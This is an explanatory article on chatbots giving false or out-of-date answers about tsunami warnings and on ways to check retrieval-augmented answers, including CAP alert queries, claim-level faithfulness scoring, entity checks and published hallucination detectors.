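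Google's AI answers use retrieval-augmented generation. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google's ordinary search ranking systems fetch the pages from its index. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, Google may also run several related searches to produce an overview for one question.

None of this shows what text, if any, the false answers were based on. Someone on X may have posted that the centre had cancelled the warning at 3:23, and Grok may have repeated it. In that case, the reply did not go beyond the retrieved data. Or Grok may have made up the time and the reason, in which case both the figure and the warning status were unsupported. The Star reports that Grok cited its sources incorrectly, which is consistent with invention or misreading but doesn't prove either. Gemini may likewise have read an old copy of the website or never opened it.

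The official bulletins were also on the open web, so either company's search may have found them. But a bulletin that reaches the model as one passage among many has no special authority. According to public descriptions, these products draw on general web pages and posts, not on a curated hazard database used to determine whether a warning is active.

### When a supported claim is out of date

Google says AI Overviews are designed to show only information supported by high-quality web results, with an even higher bar for questions where accuracy matters most. That standard is sensible for advice on preparing an emergency kit but not enough for a warning, because even a trustworthy page can be out of date half an hour after officials publish it.

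On the night of July 29, 2025, the Kauai Emergency Management Agency in Hawaii told evacuees not to return (*10:50 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning Downgraded*, 2025). It lifted the evacuation in an 11:25 pm correction to its *11:15 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded* (2025). A chatbot that retrieved only the first page at midnight and repeated it exactly would have been 100% faithful to its source, even though its answer was 35 minutes out of date.

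The right answer also depended on the island. In its *10:45 PM UPDATE* (2025), the Honolulu Department of Emergency Management told evacuees on Oahu that they could go home. The update went out at 10:51 pm, one minute after the time on Kauai's first page. Both pages were official, and each was correct for its own island, but a model that merged them into one answer for "Hawaii" would have misled somebody. Chatbots were not the only source of confusion. Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, complained afterwards that the state had suffered from "misaligned emergency communication".

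The differences were larger across the Pacific. The National Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 14* (2025), from the sister centre in Alaska, ended the advisory for southern California more than six hours before Hawaii's ended. The advisory for the last part of California continued for another day, until the centre's *Public Tsunami Message Number 35* (2025). For more than six hours, "The tsunami advisory is cancelled" was therefore true in San Diego but false in Honolulu, and a similarity search could match that sentence to a question about either city.

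Sorting pages by date only partly helps, because the dates and times on them can be misleading. The Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025) is dated July 30 in its text but August 4 on its web page. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG MSIB Tsunami Evacuation Order* (2025) has a time of 10:32 pm, which is Eastern time (4:32 pm in Hawaii). Reports of earlier warnings can also be confused with this one. The Independent reported that a warning for the San Francisco area ended at 11:54 am, but that was a tsunami warning in December 2024.

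A source supports a claim about a warning's current status only if it covers the right place and no later message has replaced it. A false cancellation is more dangerous than a missed one because it can send people back to the beach before the waves arrive, while a missed cancellation keeps them out of their homes longer than necessary. A careful system could require an official message before it tells anyone that a danger is over.

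### The same question put to official alerts

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is a standard format for emergency alerts that computers can read. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from an international standards body, defines the fields that a program needs to work out which alert is current:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| `identifier` | A unique name for the message |
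| `sent` | The date and time of issue, with the time zone |
| `status` | Whether the message is real ("Actual"), an exercise, a test, a draft or a system message |
| `msgType` | "Alert" for a first message, "Update", "Cancel", "Ack" (acknowledgement) or "Error" |
| `references` | The earlier messages that this one updates, cancels, acknowledges or rejects |
| `expires` | When the information lapses (optional) |
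| `senderName` | The issuing agency |

Each alert can also describe the area it covers. One lookup of the `status` field would have settled Gemini's argument about a test message. That field doesn't give the level of danger. NOAA, the US agency that runs both tsunami centres, puts the level in a separate code in its draft *Common Alerting Protocol Tsunami Profile* (2013), as Watch, Warning, Advisory, Information or Cancellation.

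Suppose a user asks at 3:30 pm whether Hawaii is under a warning. By then the centre has sent three bulletins. Their times and levels below are real, and the types and references are the ones that CAP would require if each bulletin replaced the one before:

| Message | `sent` | `msgType` | Level | `references` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:33 pm | Alert | Watch | None |
| 2 | 2:17 pm | Update | Watch | 1 |
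| 3 | 2:43 pm | Update | Warning | 2 |

If a program stored these messages as a knowledge graph, a SPARQL query could find the latest valid one:

```
SELECT ?level ?sent ?issuer
WHERE {
  ?m :area "Hawaii" ; :status "Actual" ;
     :level ?level ; :sent ?sent ;
     :senderName ?issuer .
  OPTIONAL { ?m :expires ?end }
  FILTER (!bound(?end) || ?end > NOW())
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?later :references ?m ; :status "Actual" ;
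           :msgType ?type .
    FILTER (?type IN ("Update", "Cancel"))
  }
}
ORDER BY DESC(?sent) LIMIT 1
```

The first filter drops expired messages. The second drops message 1, which message 2 replaced, and message 2, which message 3 replaced. One row remains: Warning, 2:43 pm, NWS Pacific Tsunami Warning Center. A system could show the user that row unchanged. The time and issuer are as useful as the level. For example, a user who reads "warning, as of 2:43 pm" at midnight can see that the answer may be old.

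The condition on `msgType` is easy to forget. An acknowledgement also refers to an earlier message, so without the condition, a county's acknowledgement of the warning would remove the warning from the result. The second `:status "Actual"` prevents a test cancellation from removing a real warning from the result.

The query would also have shown that the 3:23 pm cancellation was false, because no such message exists. Unlike a search of the open web, it could have confirmed that no bulletin was missing, since the bulletins are numbered and message 4, sent at 3:51 pm, directly follows message 3.

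The bulletins promise further messages "hourly or sooner", but message 4 came 68 minutes after message 3, and later gaps were as long as 89 minutes. If a developer had set each bulletin to expire after an hour, the query would have returned nothing for a total of 90 minutes while the warning was in force, including the 21 minutes before the 8:00 pm bulletin, when waves were already arriving. CAP lets recipients choose their own policy when `expires` is missing. The safer policy is to keep showing the last level and add that an update is overdue.

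The final bulletin would produce a row with the level "Cancellation", which is much clearer than an empty table. However, CAP also allows a cancellation that doesn't describe the event or area. The query above would return nothing for such a message, and a user couldn't tell that empty result from a broken feed, as with the methane sensors in the mine.

A program also has to distinguish between the message series for different places. The centre sent American Samoa its own series, which includes the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Information Statement Number 1* (2025). In Number 3 of that series, at 2:39 pm local time, the centre announced an advisory. In Number 3 for Hawaii, at 2:43 pm local time, it announced a warning. American Samoa's clocks are an hour behind Hawaii's, so the two messages were almost an hour apart, although their local times differ by only four minutes.

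Official records can also be wrong. The tsunami centre's first bulletin gave a magnitude of 8.0, which the centre later raised to 8.8, or about 16 times as much energy. The query accounts for such revisions by returning the newest message, but it can't answer every question. Counties decide when evacuees may go home, so a system that read only the centre's alerts would have to refer that question to the county.

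Developers can already get much of this data. NOAA digitally signs its CAP tsunami messages, so a program can detect forged or altered ones using the key on NOAA's *Common Alerting Protocol (CAP)* page. OASIS's *Example Practices* describes publishing alerts as web feeds that any program can fetch, including search engine crawlers. Two Google employees edited a companion note from OASIS (2013) that covers the difference between an expired alert and an updated one, so the company has known the format for years. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, urges authorities to sign their all-clear messages and announce them as deliberately as the original warning.

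### A test on a smaller earthquake

Stanley, Wardle and McBride, in *Earthquake News in the Age of AI*, put three questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews after a magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Malibu, California, in September 2024. They sorted the replies into 201 lines of text:

| Question | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, with the magnitude, place and date given | 43 | Accurate and descriptive |
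| What "the Malibu earthquake" teaches about preparation | 36 | Varied widely between tools |
| How best to deal with an earthquake | 122 | Highly accurate |

Claude answered the vaguer second question by saying it didn't have enough information. ChatGPT drew lessons from a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in Malibu on March 15, 2024, which never happened. It also cited a concrete beach house that had survived a wildfire, which isn't evidence about earthquakes. The researchers found the false earthquake in an online article that resembled news, and they call ChatGPT's answer "a hallucination based on a hallucination".

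The test is small and gives no error rate for any tool, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the chatbots' answers. More importantly for warnings, the earthquake was over and its facts were no longer changing. The good result on the first question is therefore weak evidence of how these tools perform during an evacuation. In a comparable test, researchers would ask the same question every few minutes during a real warning and compare each answer with the bulletin then in force.

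The AI Incident Database's *Google AI* page lists reports from September 2025 of other status errors, in which Grok and the search tool Perplexity described the activist Charlie Kirk as alive after his assassination.

In 2026 both companies' products still relied on live search. In a guide covering Grok 4.6, which was released in August, the software vendor AI Toolbox quotes xAI's description of Grok as searching "the web and X live". xAI, now called SpaceXAI, publishes the prompts for the Grok bot on X, so outsiders can read the bot's instructions but not the posts it retrieved for a particular reply. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* still warns that AI responses may include mistakes. It is unclear whether either company now checks claims about active warnings against the official feeds.

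## Checking an answer after it is written

Software could have compared Grok's false cancellation with the official bulletins before anyone saw it. Many developers instead rely on instructing the model to use only the retrieved material. *A hybrid RAG and rule-based reasoning framework for technical document analysis* (Thomas, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about operating rules, such as when to shut down a rocket engine or refer a patient to a specialist. The system includes this instruction but still produced a fabricated action unrelated to its documents.

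### Three ways of finding a rule

A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, first reads the documents and extracts their rules. Software stores each rule in up to three forms, and every question goes to all three stores. In one of the paper's examples, the rules are:

- Above 80 degrees, the fan speed increases.
- Above 40 degrees, the secondary cooling system switches on.
- Above 800 degrees and below 50 PSI, turn off the cryogenic pump.

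The user enters "temperature is 820, pressure is 45".

The logic path stores "if P, then Q" as the equivalent "not P, or Q". It matches words in the question to stored conditions, then uses a solver to test whether a statement follows from the rules. The solver adds the opposite of the statement and looks for a contradiction. The paper's worked example adds "the temperature does not exceed 80" to the fan rule and reports a contradiction, but the two are compatible because the rule doesn't cover lower temperatures. To find a contradiction, the solver would also need the fact that the temperature is above 80, but this path never compares 820 with 80.

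The graph path looks for entities whose names contain words from the question. It follows links from "temperature" to conditions such as "temperature exceeds 80", and then to the actions those conditions trigger, but it doesn't compare numbers either.

The geometric path treats each rule as a box in a space with eight dimensions, two of which are temperature and pressure, and the user's readings as a point q. A rule applies if lo ≤ q ≤ hi in every dimension, where lo and hi are the edges of its box. The point (820, 45) lies inside the pump rule's box, so the system retrieves that rule. This is essentially the comparison that the SPARQL filter made in the mine. The comparison ignores units and durations, such as "for more than 5 seconds". A reading of 86°F, which equals 30°C, therefore triggers a rule for temperatures above 30°C because 86 is more than 30.

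The system merges the results of the three paths, and the language model writes an answer from them. Merging loses some of the geometric path's precision. For some test questions, the correct result was to retrieve no rule. The geometric path alone handled 86% of these correctly and the full system only 43%, because the full system adds a rule to the prompt if any path finds it.

### How a fabricated action got in

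Thomas and colleagues cite the fabricated action as evidence that the context-only instruction reduces hallucination without eliminating it. They write that they found the root cause but don't describe it.

Their fix, a "faithfulness filter", checks extracted rules, not finished answers. It compares the important words in a rule's condition and action with the passage the rule came from, and rejects the rule if too few of them match. The fabricated action was therefore probably in an extracted rule before anyone asked a question. If so, the model that wrote the answer could have followed its instruction perfectly, because the false rule was part of the context.

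The paper also mentions a fault that would explain such a rule. An earlier extraction prompt used a real rule as an example, and the model copied it instead of extracting rules from the text. The researchers replaced that example with a made-up rule. They don't connect this fault with the fabricated action, so the link is a guess.

The fabricated action became part of a permanent test, which checks that the filter rejects it and accepts a correct paraphrase of a procedure. But the filter matches words, which is a weak test of meaning. One document states that a patient "should not be cleared for discharge without a specialist cardiology review". In two separate runs, the model extracted a correct rule from this sentence, but also a second rule, to clear the patient for discharge. The second rule reverses the sentence's meaning, but the filter can't catch it because the rule uses the document's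 own words.

The paper's most striking result is a "non-hallucination rate" of 81.2%, compared with 37.5% for keyword search and 12.5% for vector search. These percentages fit a test of only 16 questions. In a larger test, the hybrid system did no better than a simple keyword search with the same language model:

| System | Correct (of 90) | Hallucinated (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without documents | 24 | 1 |
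| Keyword search | 70 | 6 |
| Hybrid system | 69 | 6 |

The hybrid system did better on questions that combined several conditions (80% correct against 60%) but worse on questions about procedures (56% against 100%).

The hallucination counts are hard to trust. Each question has a list of forbidden words, and an answer counts as hallucinated only if it contains one of them. For example, the list for a question about engine temperature includes "blood pressure". This method would miss an invented evacuation order unless the researchers had included it in the list. The model without documents had the fewest counted hallucinations, even though it got most questions wrong.

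### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A more general check compares everything in the answer with the retrieved data:

1. Split the answer into claims that can be checked separately.
2. Match each claim to the record or passage most likely to support it.
3. Test whether the record entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the record is.
4. Delete the unsupported claims, flag them for the reader, or have the model write them again.

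The result of the third step gives a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The invented methane answer contains four claims:

| Claim | Closest record | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| S2 is above 1.0%, at 1.3% | S2 reads 1.3% | Yes |
| S2 is rising | S2 reads 1.3% | No |
| S3 will pass the limit within two hours | S3 reads 0.9% | No |
| Evacuate the east gallery | None | No |

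Its faithfulness is therefore 1/4, or 0.25.

The score depends on how the software splits the answer. If it counted "S2 is above 1.0%" and "S2 is at 1.3%" separately, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4. Adding correct statements about S1, S3 and S4 to the original four claims would also raise the score, to 4/7, or 0.57, even though the answer would still contain the evacuation order. A minimum score is therefore a poor safeguard, and it is better to act on each unsupported claim regardless of the score.

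Checkers also need a definition of "supported". A prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) instructs model judges to fail an answer that contradicts the context or adds new information. They should pass an answer that is incomplete or irrelevant to the question, as long as the context supports its facts.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put the whole procedure into practice. A rule-based program splits each answer, and a word search finds related text in the source. A language model, Qwen2.5 32B, then judges whether the source supports the claim. The software doesn't simply accept its answer. It reads the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word and calculates:

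support = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "No" 0.6, support is 0.25. The system treats any claim below 0.5 as unsupported.

When the source is a table of readings, ordinary code can do part of the checking more reliably. Once a program has identified the sensor and the limit in a claim, it can compare, for example, a reading of 1.3 with a limit of 1.0.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

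Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of repairing an unsupported claim. In one example, the source gives a possible prison sentence of 15 years but no arrest date, while the answer reads, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison."

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the claim | Nothing remains |
| Replace it with source text | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." |
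| Have a model rewrite it | "She could face 15 years in prison." |

Deletion removed a correct statement because the program had kept it in the same claim as the false date. In the mine this could be dangerous. If the program treated "S2 is above 1.0%, at 1.3% and rising" as one claim, the word "rising" would make the whole claim unsupported. Deleting the claim would remove the only reading above the limit.

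The researchers applied the repairs to 916 answers that a separate detector had flagged. Deletion kept 64% of the text on average, and rewriting kept 80%. A Llama model used as a judge detected unsupported content in 91% of the original answers, 65% after deletion and 71% after rewriting. Deletion also scored better than rewriting with two other judges, but the researchers point out that a system can improve this measure just by deleting more.

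The verifier also removed a lot of sound material. It flagged 86% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were ones they had marked. The system edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that annotators considered free of unsupported content. When it used deletion, it removed an average of 2.7 claims from each of these answers. Some of those edits may have been right, because the annotators could have missed errors.

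Replacing an unsupported claim can also introduce a sentence that is faithful to the source but out of place. In a restaurant overview, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the atmosphere with a sentence from the source about the menu.

For hazard monitoring, flagging unsupported claims is probably the best default. The interface could show "Evacuate the east gallery" with the label "not in the retrieved records". The operator would then know to look for a rule or another reading before acting. Flagging also preserves a correct claim when the checker is wrong, but operators would learn to ignore flags if too many were false.

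### Checks that don't need a language model

Simpler programs can catch many additions at almost no cost:

| Check | What it catches in the methane answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare numbers and units with the records | "two hours" | A real reading attached to the wrong sensor |
| Compare named entities with the records | "the east gallery" | A real sensor that is the wrong answer |
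| Flag future-tense and imperative sentences | "will pass", "evacuate" | "S3 is heading for the limit" |
| Fill a fixed template from the query result | All five additions | A query that answers the wrong question |

The number check has to include units. A program that looked only for "80" would have accepted the advice to stop at a rod position of 80% in the reactor test loop, because the model's instructions contained a limit of 80°C. The check should also link each number to its sensor, or "S1 reads 1.3%" will pass because 1.3 is somewhere in the records. Correct calculations cause false alarms when their results are not in the records. To check "S2 is 0.3 percentage points over the limit", the program has to repeat the subtraction.

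Mulakkayala and colleagues check that the model's repairs don't introduce new errors. Before the system accepts a repair, a program looks for numbers, dates and names that are not in the source, and the verifier tests the text again. Of the 1,686 repairs the model proposed, 913 passed.

*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies entity checks to retrieval-augmented answers in general. In the forest fire system, a strict check against the query result would have flagged both South Forest and North Forest, while a looser check against a list of every forest in the region would have flagged neither, provided both were real places. A program also needs a list of alternative names, or it will flag "the second sensor" when the records call it S2.

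Flagging commands and predictions is crude but useful, because these additions are the most likely to change what an operator does. The program would also flag a recommendation copied from an approved procedure or a forecast from a weather service, but it could accept these if the answer cited the source and the text matched it.

None of the first three checks catches "rising", because it contains no number or name and is in the present tense. A developer could add a list of trend words, but a model can always express the same idea in words that aren't on the list.

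Templates avoid the problem because the model writes no free text. The mine could use two:

```
{sensor} reads {value}% methane, above the {limit}% limit.
{sensor} has sent no reading since {time}.
```

Software fills the gaps in a template from the query result, so the operator sees "S2 reads 1.3% methane, above the 1.0% limit" and "S4 has sent no reading since 06:10". The template's fixed words can still be wrong. If a developer wrote "All sensors are below the limit" for every empty result, the template would produce a false statement whenever a sensor was silent. Templates also cover only questions someone anticipated. A system could use them for readings and alarms and show the model's explanations in a separate part of the screen.

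### A detector that reads the graph

An entity check can't catch a wrong answer that is also in the retrieved data. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) addresses this problem for systems in which a language model receives part of a knowledge graph and picks entities from it as the answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might pick Sydney instead of Canberra when both are in the graph.

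KG-Guard checks each chosen entity with a small neural network:

1. It turns the name of every entity and relation in the retrieved graph into a vector.
2. It marks the entities that the question mentions and those that the language model chose.
3. It adds a node for the question and connects it to the entities the question mentions.
4. A graph network updates each entity's vector using its neighbours and the relations between them.
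5. A classifier combines the chosen entity's vector with the question's and estimates the probability that the choice is wrong.

The researchers trained the detector on answers that they had compared with the correct ones. By their definition, a "hallucinated" entity is one that doesn't match a correct answer. The table gives F1 scores for finding these entities:

| Benchmark | KG-Guard | Flagging every answer | GPT-5-mini as judge, better setup |
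|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 82.0 | 65.9 | 59.2 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 87.4 | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| PUGG (Polish) | 84.3 | 83.5 | 82.6 |

KG-Guard's result on WebQSP is impressive. It caught 81% of the wrong entities, while GPT-5-mini caught less than half. The other two scores are much less informative, because about 72% of the entities in those tests were wrong and a program that flagged everything would score 83.5. On PUGG, KG-Guard caught 94% of the wrong entities, but its precision implies that it also flagged more than half of the correct ones. A developer could raise the threshold to reduce these false alarms, but KG-Guard would then miss more errors.

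KG-Guard's lead over the judge also depends on which system produces the answers. When the researchers switched to a system with a fine-tuned language model, the judge, GPT-5-mini, did better than KG-Guard on all three benchmarks, scoring 85.9 against 77.4 on WebQSP. They trained a new detector each time they changed the system, so an operator who replaced the language model might need to collect new labelled errors.

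The flags helped the language model correct its answers. When the software sent flagged entities back for another attempt, up to five times, the share of WebQSP questions with exactly the right set of answers rose from 43% to 60%.

KG-Guard doesn't check sentences, so in the methane answer it could assess the choice of S2 but not "rising", "within two hours" or "evacuate". It might assess even S2 poorly, because it represents entities by vectors of their names and has no step that compares a reading with a limit.

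### How many errors detectors catch

Most research on checking whole answers uses RAGTruth, an annotated 2024 collection of news summaries, business overviews and answers to questions. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists RAGTruth's four categories of error: evident conflicts with the source, subtle conflicts with it, evident additions that have no basis in it, and subtle additions that have no basis in it.

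The best recent results come from Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*. They trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to find unsupported passages. During training, a larger model read its faulty reasoning and asked guiding questions without revealing the answer. In use, the small model works alone. The researchers also collected earlier detectors' scores. These F1 scores measure only whether a detector can tell that an answer contains an unsupported passage:

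| Detector | Answers from structured data | All answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 61.9 | 52.0 |
| RAG-HAT (2024) | 91.6 | 83.9 |
| LettuceDetect-Large (2025) | 88.5 | 79.2 |
| Grounded in Context (2025) | 72.2 | 83.1 |
| SOPO (2026) | 92.0 | 84.8 |

The best score has risen by less than a point since 2024. The high scores on structured data are also partly due to how common errors are there. If the test answers have the same 68.6% error rate as the whole collection, a program that flagged every answer would score about 81.

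Finding the exact unsupported passage is much harder. SOPO's F1 for this was 63.3, and GPT-5's was 42.9. Human annotators had marked only 31% of the text that GPT-5 flagged. Some of the rest may have been real errors, because *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that the original annotators missed many unsupported passages.

A detector's score can also drop on new material. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector that scored 99.6 on answers in which a model had hallucinated on request, but 66–69 on errors that models had made by themselves. A developer should therefore test a detector on real mistakes from the system it will check.

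Mulakkayala and colleagues published counts for their detector, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, which show more clearly what an operator would experience. The detector caught 78.5% of the RAGTruth answers with unsupported content and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. These results came from the best of five training runs, one of which produced a detector that didn't work.

In that test, 35% of the answers had unsupported content. A newer model writing from a knowledge graph would probably make fewer errors. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, had Nemotron-3-Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, put graph triples into sentences. It added unsupported content to 9 of 110 texts, or about 8%. The table applies the Llama detector's error rates to 1,000 answers at each of these base rates:

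| Per 1,000 answers | Base rate 35% | Base rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with unsupported content | 349 | 80 |
| Caught | 274 | 63 |
| Missed | 75 | 17 |
| False alarms | 65 | 92 |

At the lower rate, about 60% of the alarms are false, because the same detector has more sound answers to flag by mistake. The figures in the second column are also optimistic, since they are calculated as if the remaining errors were as easy to find as those in RAGTruth.

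### Wrong records, sound warnings and shared blind spots

Even a perfect checker would approve an answer that repeated a wrong record. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that a high faithfulness score shows that an answer is consistent with its source, not that the answer is true. Out-of-date sources cause the same problem, as the tsunami bulletins showed. If the hybrid system retrieved its reversed discharge rule, an answer that told a nurse to discharge the patient would score 1.0. Comparing the answer with the original document instead of the extracted rule could reveal the error.

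A retrieved rule can also be correct but not apply. Thomas and colleagues let users' feedback adjust the edges of the boxes in their geometric store. In a test with deliberately wrong thresholds, the feedback raised overall accuracy from 80% to 90%, but it moved one pressure threshold from 45.6 to 285.6 when the true value was 50. The system would then retrieve that rule at the wrong pressures, and a checker that compared the answer with the retrieved rule would not detect the error.

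Strict checking can also remove a sensible warning. "S4 may have failed" might be the most useful thing a model could add to the methane answer, but a strict checker would delete it because the records don't entail it. "Evacuate the east gallery" could be the right advice under a rule the system failed to retrieve. Before rejecting a warning, the software could search for a rule that supports it. If it found none, it could flag the warning as the model's suggestion so the operator could still consider it.

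A language model used to check an answer may accept the same plausible additions that the writing model made. Priyanka and colleagues tested this with two model judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on texts by Nemotron and by a much older fine-tuned model, T5. The T5 texts contained ten contradictions or altered names, of which DeepSeek caught all ten and GLM eight. Twelve texts contained plausible additions, nine by Nemotron and three by T5, and the judges flagged only one of these texts.

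The judges and the writers were models from different developers, so using another company's model as the checker doesn't solve the problem. The sample is small, and the judges assessed each text as a whole with extended reasoning turned off. Checking claim by claim might work better. Still, the judges missed plausible additions, which matter most here because they are the form overreach takes. A program that compares numbers and names with the records doesn't share this weakness, because its results don't depend on how plausible a statement sounds.
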